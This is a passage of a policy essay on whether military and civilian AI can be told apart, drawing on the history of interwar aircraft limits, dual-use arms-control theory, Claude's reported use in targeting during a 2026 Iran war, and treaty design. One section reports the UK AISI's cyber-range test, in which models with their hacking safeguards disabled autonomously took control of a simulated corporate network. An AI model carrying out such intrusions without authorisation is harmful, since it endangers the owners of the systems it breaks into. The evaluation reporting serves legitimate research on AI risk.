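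Other critics doubt that governments could slow research that everybody can read. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of them imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about better training data. Its model seems a little smarter, but the standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it contacts its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have probably copied the method. According to another participant, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, accepts part of this and has said that regulators must do most of the work of slowing research, because openness alone would not be enough.

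The same critic would prefer to dismantle the chip industry, including its factories and the machines that equip them. Rebuilding it might take ten to twenty years. The naval powers of 1922 did not go that far, scrapping ships but keeping their shipyards. Plan A's defenders replied that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little under the plan, because everyone else would have far more, but might gain a great deal if all other chips had been destroyed.

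Verification would be a large job because the plan involves monitoring many companies. Kokotajlo's team thinks it is manageable, since about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. They estimate that monitoring equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre. They are less confident about the politics, giving a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments adopt something like Plan A. Even if governments did, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

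### What governments have proposed

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have proposed a joint lab with a monopoly on frontier AI. Some official ideas resemble parts of one. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" to CERN, the shared physics laboratory near Geneva. The gigafactories would give European researchers and companies more computing power but would not require anyone else to stop training models. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, which would coordinate policy but not build models.

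In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended almost the opposite of a joint lab, a national programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) studies what precautions the American government would need if it took direct control of AGI development. A national project of that kind could later admit allies, much as COMSAT existed before Intelsat, but it would begin as one side's attempt to reach AGI before its rivals.

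Talks between the United States and China have been much more modest. In September 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the presidents' next meeting. That month the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After another meeting in November, President Trump said the two countries had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

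## The attempts to limit aircraft, 1919–1934

In 1918 the French company Farman designed a heavy bomber called the Goliath. The war ended before any reached the front, so Farman fitted the aircraft with about a dozen passenger seats, and by 1920 Goliaths were flying between Paris and London. A few years later the French armed forces bought Goliaths as bombers. Any government that wanted to cap air forces had to decide what to do about aircraft that could serve as either airliners or bombers.

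### The experts at Washington

At the conference that capped battleships in 1922, a committee of aviation experts from the five naval powers also studied limits on aircraft "as to Numbers, Character and Use", in the words of their report's title (Aviation Week, 1922). They concluded that no effective limit on the number or characteristics of military or commercial aircraft was practicable. The only exception was for airships and other lighter-than-air craft.

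According to a cable in the Taranaki Daily News' *Air Forces* (1921), the experts could not recommend a number of military aeroplanes for each country because nobody could limit the peacetime aeroplanes that were easy to convert for war. A cap on air forces alone would have favoured the country with the most airliners, and extending it to airliners would have held back an industry that had barely started.

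Airships were easier to limit because of their size. A large Zeppelin was about as long as a battleship and needed a shed big enough to hold it, so a country could hardly build a fleet of them in secret. But the conference did not act on the exception, and the naval treaty does not limit airships.

Merchant ships could also carry guns, and the delegates dealt with that in one clause. As Salmond reported to his government, the five powers agreed not to prepare merchant ships in peacetime for arming, except by strengthening their decks to take 6-inch guns. They could allow this because an armed liner was a poor cruiser and could never be a battleship. A converted airliner of the early 1920s, however, was much closer to a real bomber.

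*Aerial Bombardment* (Royse, 1928) offers a less charitable explanation. It argues that no country has ever voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage, and that international conferences ban what soldiers don't need. In 1899, for example, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons, when balloons were almost useless for bombing. Even the battleship treaty can fit this argument, since its ratios roughly followed the strength each navy already had. On this view, the powers left aircraft unrestricted in 1922 because they expected to need them.

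Both explanations are probably partly right. The same conference failed to limit submarines, which nobody could mistake for civilian vessels, so the dual-use problem can't be the only reason negotiators left a weapon out. But the naval officer J. O. Fisher, who wrote the introduction to Royse's book, also took conversion seriously. He thought that if every country gave up its warplanes, the one with the largest commercial air fleet could take command of the air.

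The conference also tried to regulate how countries used aircraft in war. It appointed a commission of lawyers, who met at The Hague. Their 1923 draft rules allowed bombing only of military targets, but no government ratified them.

### A civil aeroplane, defined by numbers

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 forbade Germany to have an air force, and the Allies also stopped it from building any aircraft until May 1922. After that, German companies could build civil aeroplanes, so the Allies had to define what counted as one.

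France and Britain settled on limits to the performance and size of German aircraft. Any aircraft beyond the limits counted as military, and Germany had to destroy it, according to *German Aircraft* (1922), a report from Paris in New Zealand's Evening Post. The figures below come from the same newspaper's *German Air Traffic* (1922), which summarises a statement by Laurent Eynac, the French under-secretary for air. The last column adds what each limit meant for an airline.

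| What the Allies limited | Maximum | Cost to an airline |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 4,000 metres | Less room to fly over mountains and bad weather |
| Speed | 170 km/h | Slower services and less power in reserve |
| Load | 600 kg | Room for about eight people without luggage |
| Range | A fixed maximum of fuel | More stops on long routes |
| Rigid airships | 30,000 cubic metres | Too small for a regular ocean service |
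| Semi-rigid airships | 25,000 cubic metres | As above |
| Non-rigid airships | 20,000 cubic metres | As above |

An aeroplane counted as military if it exceeded any one of these limits. The Allies needed several because bombers and fighters had different strengths. The Gotha bombers that raided London in 1917 flew at only about 140 km/h, so a speed limit alone would not have covered them, but they could fly above 4,000 metres. The rules also banned pilotless aircraft and any aeroplane with fittings for weapons.

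The Committee of Guarantee, an Allied body resident in Germany, enforced the rules. Germany had to declare every aircraft factory and give the committee a register of all its aircraft, pilots and student pilots. Companies could keep only as many spare engines and parts as their civil aeroplanes strictly needed.

This was a two-tier regime, though the Allies had imposed it on a defeated country. Capping performance had one advantage over limiting tonnage, because performance was close to what the Allies feared. A clever designer could get more fighting power out of a 10,000-ton cruiser, but an aeroplane that flew at 180 km/h broke the rule whatever its design. The disadvantage was that airlines wanted the same qualities as air forces, so a fixed cap would leave German airlines further behind as aircraft improved elsewhere.

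German manufacturers made this complaint at once. Felix Kasinger, the director of their association, told the Daily Telegraph's *German Aircraft* (1922) that military and civil aircraft were not yet sharply distinct. He also argued that the limits made flying more dangerous. The airlines' international association wanted aeroplanes to be able to cruise on two-thirds of their power, leaving a third for bad weather. A rule that kept aeroplanes underpowered would reduce that reserve. Kasinger was defending his members' business, but the safety argument seems sound.

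### What the rules did to German aviation

The Daily Telegraph reported that the new limits made useless nearly every commercial aircraft German companies had designed since the war. The Allies let airlines keep flying a few aircraft that exceeded the limits. Airship construction would stop after one large ship was built for the United States. That ship became the *Los Angeles* and held more than twice the permitted volume of gas. Zeppelin engineers were already preparing to build airships in Spain for a service to South America.

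Aeroplane makers moved abroad too. Dornier built its flying boats in Italy, Rohrbach worked in Denmark, and Junkers opened factories near Moscow and in Sweden. The rules therefore did more to push German companies' production of large aircraft abroad than to prevent it. Eynac admitted that German construction in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Spain was a "delicate point". He also worried about production within Germany, which he thought could soon build a fleet of 5,000 to 20,000 commercial aeroplanes. From 1925 the German army secretly trained military pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where the Committee of Guarantee had no access.

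The Allies lifted the limits in 1926, largely because Germany could obstruct flights across the middle of Europe. From January 1923 it could refuse to let foreign airlines cross its territory, and it treated foreign airliners that broke the Allies' own limits as military aircraft. French and British companies that wanted to fly to Prague or Warsaw therefore had a commercial reason to want the limits lifted. Relations had also improved after the Locarno agreements of October 1925, in which Germany accepted its western borders.

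By April 1926 negotiators in Paris had agreed on air routes but were still arguing over how to separate military from commercial aviation. Germany wanted airlines to be allowed to employ former air force officers, Reuters reported in the Poverty Bay Herald's *An Air-Service Question* (1926). On 7 May Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium and Japan signed a protocol, which the UK Parliament's treaty record (1926) lists as an agreement on applying Article 198 of the Versailles treaty, the ban on a German air force. The Allies kept the ban and some restrictions on soldiers learning to fly but dropped the performance limits, so they now relied more on telling civil pilots from military ones than on telling the aircraft apart.

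Later events justified some of their fears. Erhard Milch, a director of the new national airline, Luft Hansa, went on to organise Hitler's air force. The Junkers 52 entered service as an airliner in 1932, and German crews used it as a bomber in Spain four years later. But it was an ordinary airliner for its time, and forbidding it would have kept German airlines well behind everyone else's.

### The French plan at Geneva

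When about sixty countries met at Geneva in February 1932 for the League of Nations' disarmament conference, France proposed to take large airliners away from national governments. The conference's air commission had already agreed that any reduction in air forces depended on stopping countries from using civil aircraft for war.

The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals on the Internationalisation of Civil Air Transport* (1932) gives the details. Only international bodies called Air Transport Unions would be allowed to own transport aircraft above a certain size. All the countries of Europe would belong to one union. Each union would decide which routes to open and hire international companies to fly them, with pilots from all the member countries. A government could have an unprofitable route to a colony if it paid the losses.

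Countries could still have small civil aircraft of their own. France suggested defining "small" by the weight of an empty aeroplane and the volume of an airship, and thought a limit on engine power might also be necessary. It left the actual weights blank. Six years after the war's victors had given up defining a German civil aeroplane, the world's governments would have had to agree on a definition for everyone. (The Germans had at least shown them which numbers would cause arguments.)

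The French plan did make the definition easier to enforce. Under the German rules, an inspector who found a large aircraft had to decide whether it was really civil. Under the French plan, any large aircraft in national hands would have been a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The United States applied the same reasoning to uranium mines in 1946, when it proposed an Atomic Development Authority.

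But the aircraft would still have stood on national airfields, where a government could seize them. Members would promise not to, and only the League would have the right to requisition them. France wanted the League to have that right so that it could act against an aggressor, which meant that the airliners would also have been a reserve air force for the League. The unions would also share out orders for new aircraft among the member countries' factories, which was fair but would have maintained an industry in each country that could build bombers if the system broke down.

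A League of Nations summary of the proposals also lists French requests to place bombers at the disposal of an international authority and to create an international police force.

### Who wanted it and who didn't

France's allies in eastern Europe and several smaller countries, including Spain, were sympathetic. They were most afraid of attack from the air and had few airlines to lose. The large powers had more objections.

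Germany had no legal air force, so civil aviation was its only air strength. It wanted other countries to abolish their air forces and leave its airlines alone. The United States had private airlines that flew mostly within its own borders, thousands of miles from any enemy, and saw little reason to place them under a foreign body. Britain wanted to keep control of its air routes to the empire, and to keep the bombers it used against rebels in places such as Iraq.

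British ministers nevertheless accepted the French diagnosis. Stanley Baldwin told Parliament in November 1932 that the bomber would always get through, and that abolishing air forces would still leave civil aviation, with its potential bombers. In March 1933 Britain presented a draft treaty that would have limited each of the largest powers to 500 military aircraft and banned bombing, except for "police purposes" in outlying regions. Germany would have had no military aircraft. The draft's eventual aim was to abolish military aircraft entirely, but this depended on effective supervision of civil aviation, which the draft left to a commission to work out.

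The negotiations deadlocked because France would not give up its bombers while Germany had airliners that it could convert, and Germany would not hand over its airliners while France had bombers. Hitler's government left the conference in October 1933. The main commission met for the last time in June 1934, and in March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force.

Germany demanded equal rights and France demanded security first, and that dispute would probably have prevented a treaty on aircraft even if bombers had been easy to tell from airliners. The conference also failed to agree on tanks and heavy guns, which have almost no civilian use. Civil aviation did, however, prevent a partial agreement that might have been possible before 1933, when Britain and France both wanted some limit on bombing.

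### Vaynman and Volpe's two scales

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe try to explain why some dual-use technologies are easier to limit than others. Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so they rate technologies on two scales instead of classifying each one as dual use or not.

One scale is distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military from civil use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the military and civil versions come from the same production process, how countries deploy them, and how fast one can become the other. When the two are hard to distinguish, a treaty needs more inspection to catch cheating.

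The other scale is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration makes inspection riskier for the country that allows it. An inspector checking a drone factory for armed drones may learn about many other weapons and commercial products, whereas an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks. The two scales give four combinations.

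| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles | Battleships: inspection would reveal too much, but a treaty needs little of it |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: a treaty needs close inspection, which countries can tolerate | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: a treaty needs close inspection, which countries won't accept |

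Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall there. They studied 24 technologies, which made 29 cases because some changed position over time. Five cases were in the dead zone, and the only arms control agreement among them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no real system for checking compliance.

Battleships fit the theory well. Heavy guns and thick armour made them easy to recognise, so the powers that signed the 1922 naval treaty did without inspectors and kept their shipyards closed to one another. Nuclear technology fits too. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but there are few such plants, and countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty let inspectors into them. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors working for the Soviet Union would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants. They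 did not expect the visits to reveal anything about their armed forces, and they saw some benefit in showing Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

The best evidence for the theory is probably a case in which the technology changed while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the military, so the Americans asked for inspections at both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Better satellites also helped, but a 1971 American intelligence estimate emphasised the visible differences between the rockets.

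Aircraft are harder to fit to the theory. Vaynman and Volpe class them with battleships, as easy to tell apart and widely used, and point to later agreements such as the 1990 treaty that limited combat aircraft in Europe. That is fair for 1990, when a fighter jet looked nothing like an airliner, but not for 1922, when the five powers' own experts proposed no limit and gave as their reason the ease of converting civilian aircraft to military use. If the aircraft of the 1920s belong with the hard-to-distinguish technologies, the failures at Washington and Geneva fit the theory much better. Reclassifying a case after seeing how it turned out is suspect, but the experts wrote down their reason a century before the theory existed.

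The scale of integration explains less. Airlines were tiny in 1922 and few parts of the economy depended on them, but governments were protecting an industry they expected to have, which a measure of present use would miss. The objections to the French plan were mostly about who would own the airliners and run the routes, whereas the theory is about inspectors learning secrets. Nuclear technology was as narrowly used in 1946, when the plan for an atomic authority failed, as in 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed. Vaynman and Volpe accept that politics can prevent an agreement that the technology would allow.

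Between the wars, a limit on bombers had to cover airliners as well, because a bomber could pass as an airliner. The Allies could impose such a limit on Germany because it had lost the First World War, and even there it lasted only four years. Countries that were free to refuse had to limit both or neither, and they limited neither. Negotiators never solved this problem, but by 1990 jet engines, radar and weapons had made combat aircraft too specialised to pass as airliners.

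## Military use of general-purpose AI models

A general-purpose AI model can move from civilian to military use with much less modification than a 1920s airliner needed to carry bombs, and sometimes with none. Armed forces already use in combat models that companies built mainly for programmers and office workers, so a cap on those models would also limit armed forces.

### Claude in the Iran war

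The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. At the time, Maven was reportedly running Claude, which Anthropic also sells to businesses and the public.

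One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The cause is still disputed. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, The Next Web, June 2026).

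Everyone quoted here has a reason to blame someone else, so the Pentagon's findings would be better evidence than any of these statements. Amodei's answer still matters for judging a treaty, because if the company that made the model could not tell how its own customer had used it, a foreign inspector would have little chance of finding out.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for every lawful purpose. When the talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by its contractors on Pentagon work.

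The Pentagon relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco rejected one designation and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which Defense News described as a victory for President Trump (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had enough grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a security risk. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further challenge (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*).

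The courts were interpreting American procurement law, so their rulings don't settle who ought to decide how an army uses AI. Anthropic was willing to sell Claude to the military, and the dispute was entirely about uses. The company tried to use a contract to separate civil from military AI, or at least acceptable from unacceptable military AI, and its own government refused to accept the distinction. If a treaty relied on companies' terms of use to keep civilian models out of weapons, a defence ministry could punish its supplier for insisting on those terms.

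### Breaking into a test network

The clearest evidence that one model can serve both purposes comes from a hacking test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. An American security firm helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections and many of the protections that experts recommend. The designers did not plant a weakness for the models to find. To succeed, a model had to gain administrative control of the research section without human help.

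| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. As recently as April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat its small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the progress since then a rapid advance.

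*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. One Windows security feature did not work in the simulation, the software lacked the latest updates, and a setup error gave the models better access at the start than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most companies now use. However, it had no careless employees or forgotten old machines, which usually help attackers. The result is strong evidence that these models can get into a well-built network that nobody is defending, but much weaker evidence of how they would perform against an alert opponent.

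Both successful models are general-purpose products. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of models getting better at programming and more autonomous. Companies also pay security testers to break into their networks, which is much the same work as a foreign intelligence service does, but with the owner's consent. Farman had to install seats to turn a bomber into an airliner, whereas converting these models for attack mostly meant switching off safeguards.

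### Where AI falls on the two scales

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in their "dead zone", where military and civil uses are hard to tell apart and both are widespread. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies their scales of distinguishability and integration to foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, agrees that these models score high on integration because they combine with almost everything. Distinguishability varies with the stage of development, so Hickey rates each stage separately.

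Hickey also offers a simple way to think about spillover. If civilian capability rises by x percent and military capability rises by y percent as a result, the ratio

y / x

shows how much of each civilian advance the armed forces receive. A ratio near 1 means that a rival can't regard any civilian advance as harmless. In 2024 Hickey thought the ratio was low, because models were too unreliable for most military work and armies would need long testing and retraining to adopt them. That judgement has aged quickly. For hacking the ratio must now be close to 1, since the civilian and military skills are nearly the same. For steering a missile it is probably still close to zero. A single figure for "AI" would hide this difference.

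### From chips to decisions

The claim that nobody can separate civil from military AI is therefore too broad to test as a whole, but it is easier to judge one layer at a time.

| Layer | What an outsider could learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Roughly how many a country has bought | Who will use them, and for what |
| Data centres | Location, size and power use | Whose work is running inside |
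| General models | Abilities, through testing | The purposes its users have in mind |
| Fine-tuned versions | The purpose, if inspectors see the training data | Versions nobody declares |
| Weapons | Type, number and often range | Which software is on board |
| Decisions to use force | The rules an army says it follows | How much thought a human gave each decision |

Chips are a little easier to sort into military and civilian types than people often assume. Hickey points out that weapons need tough, secure and reliable chips more than fast ones, so armies often use older types in them. The newest chips are mostly in data centres, where they might be used to model the climate or plan a war. Hickey calls limits on these chips a coarse tool because they hold back both the civilian economy and the armed forces.

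Satellites can detect a large data centre and measure its heat, and its power use may show that somebody is training a model there, but neither can show who the customer is. A government could promise to keep military work in separate buildings, and inspectors could then visit the civilian ones. But the promise would mean little if the army could copy a finished model from a civilian building to its own.

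General models are the hardest layer. A model that can help a doctor diagnose patients can also help with battlefield triage, and planning several moves ahead is as useful to a general staff as to a company. Klyman and Piliero contrast this with nuclear power, saying that a country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel. They think neither step has a peaceful purpose. This overstates the difference somewhat, since France extracts plutonium to make reactor fuel. Even so, nuclear electricity requires neither step, and the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries that aim to keep civilian nuclear programmes from leading to weapons. No one has identified an ability whose removal would make a general model useless to an army but leave it useful for civilian work.

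Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training for a particular job, leaves better evidence of military purpose than a model's original training does. The original training data covers almost everything, while a collection of labelled satellite photographs of missile launchers has a fairly obvious purpose. Since 2025, Anthropic has sold American national security agencies special versions of Claude that refuse less often to work with classified material. But fine-tuning is cheap and easy to repeat in secret, and many military users can get what they need by giving an ordinary model the right documents and instructions. An army would also be reluctant to show an inspector the photographs, because they would reveal what its satellites can see.

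Weapons are much easier to recognise. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American system for shooting down missiles. In 2009 Vladimir Putin welcomed a plan to deploy it in Europe against Iranian missiles, because the system would have been of little use against Russian ones. Russia could infer something about American intentions from those limits. A more general model might learn to track other kinds of missile, which would weaken that inference, but it could not make the interceptors fly further without new hardware.

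The AI in some weapons may diverge from civilian AI, as bombers diverged from airliners. A drone has little room for chips and can't wait for an answer from a distant data centre, so Hickey expects drones to use smaller, more specialised models than office assistants do. The military will probably keep using the same models as civilians for planning, intelligence analysis, research and hacking, which don't have these constraints.

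The final layer is the decision to use force. A rule that a human must decide is easy to state, whatever model the army uses, but hard to check. American forces struck 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. People could still have reviewed each target carefully. Officers may have prepared many of the targets earlier, and even an hour of one person's attention for each would have required only 42 people working at any one time. An outsider who knew only the number of strikes could not tell whether people reviewed the targets carefully or merely approved whatever Maven suggested.

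### Designing systems to be told apart

Hickey thinks governments could make some of these distinctions easier, and takes the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 as a model. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They could agree to this because both considered these missiles destabilising and were confident they could recognise them. Inspectors counted missiles, checked serial numbers and watched the destruction. The treaty lasted until 2019.

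By analogy, developers could build narrow military models that differ clearly from the general ones used in the economy. States could also agree to forbid particular abilities, such as self-replication. Hickey admits that the industry is moving towards ever more general models, and concludes that limits on weapons are more practical than limits on models. A treaty might, for example, restrict which missiles or drones can carry a general model.

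*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. The inspectors used a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. The missiles had a physical difference that neither side could dispute, so engineers only had to find a way to measure it. Fujimoto and Benz say AI has no comparable test. Researchers can partly work out what is happening inside a model, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

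A better precedent for deliberate design is the SALT II treaty of 1979, which both sides largely observed for some years although it never came into force. It required bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles to look different from those that didn't. The US Air Force added curved fairings to the wing roots of its B-52G missile carriers so that Soviet satellites could identify them. That worked because nobody can reshape a fleet of bombers quickly. A developer could put a digital label on a civilian model, but an army could remove it in minutes. Hickey accepts that inspectors would struggle even to confirm which model a weapon was using, because its owner could change the software after they left.

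So design can help with weapons, which have hardware to inspect. It helps little with Claude in a targeting office or an OpenAI model in an enemy's network, because the only military hardware involved may be an ordinary computer.

### What governments treat as separable

In law and diplomacy, governments already act as if they can separate military AI from other AI by its use. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it covers systems that are also sold for civilian purposes. This causes little difficulty because the Act regulates product safety and was never meant to limit armed forces.

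The United States and China have discussed human control over decisions made with AI. After the two presidents met in November 2026, China's account said that the countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained this. For now it is one official's description of a conversation, and it doesn't define "involved", which in some sense covers an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets.

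After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November to start writing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

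Klyman and Piliero argue that governments can restrain behaviour even when they can't contain a technology. The Incidents at Sea Agreement limited how closely US and Soviet ships could manoeuvre around each other but did not restrict the ships themselves, so it did not go out of date when the navies got better ones. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, although both countries kept the ability to do it.

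Rules on how countries use AI are worth having, but they can't replace a two-tier regime because they don't limit how much AI anyone builds. A cap on training would restrict general models, where civil and military AI are hardest to tell apart.

### The problem of a military exemption

If general models are also military equipment, negotiators of a treaty that caps them have to decide whether the cap applies to armed forces. Exempting armed forces, as the European Union did, would be easy, but it would let a government avoid the cap by describing its largest training run as a defence project and keeping inspectors away on grounds of secrecy. The resulting model would be just as good at writing software and doing research as a civilian one, and the government could pass it to its companies whenever it liked.

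Without a military exemption, countries in the lower tier would have to accept weaker armed forces than they could otherwise have. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted a similar limit, and many of them had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. But they gave up only one kind of weapon and could freely improve the rest of their forces. An AI cap would affect intelligence, planning, supply, hacking and weapons research. Some military AI would be unaffected, because the small models in drones and missiles often take far less computing power to train than any proposed limit.

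Supporters of a cap can reply that armies only need to be strong relative to other armies. If every national developer is under the same cap, no country is worse off against a rival. The naval powers used this reasoning in 1922, when they scrapped ships and roughly kept their ranking.

The reply works for countries that start level, but the leading countries in AI don't. Suppose one trains its best models with 10²⁶ FLOP and its rival with 2.5×10²⁵, a fourfold difference. The 1922 treaty preserved most of the American lead over Japan, but a common cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would remove the AI leader's advantage in training altogether, and both American and Chinese generals would notice this.

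The leader would keep some other advantages. A country with more chips could run more copies of the permitted models, which would help with jobs like sorting through intelligence. Extra chips would matter less in hacking, where a thousand attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price would cost $168,000, an amount any serious military could afford. Countries with large conventional forces would also gain if AI had been helping countries with smaller forces catch up.

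Cheating is a bigger weakness in the reply. A cruiser somewhat over its declared weight did not decide a naval war. On AISI's network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. A pass-or-fail test may exaggerate the gap between the models, and results from one network don't show what would happen in a war. Still, a country that secretly trained a model slightly better than the cap allowed might be able to break into systems that its rivals' models could not, and do so within a day. Defence ministries would want far more certainty about compliance than the naval powers had, and countries outside the treaty would not be bound by it.

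A joint lab adds another difficulty, because its models would be stronger than those of any member's armed forces. An equal cap keeps the members level with one another only if none of them can use the lab's models for its own military purposes, and that would depend on who controlled the lab.
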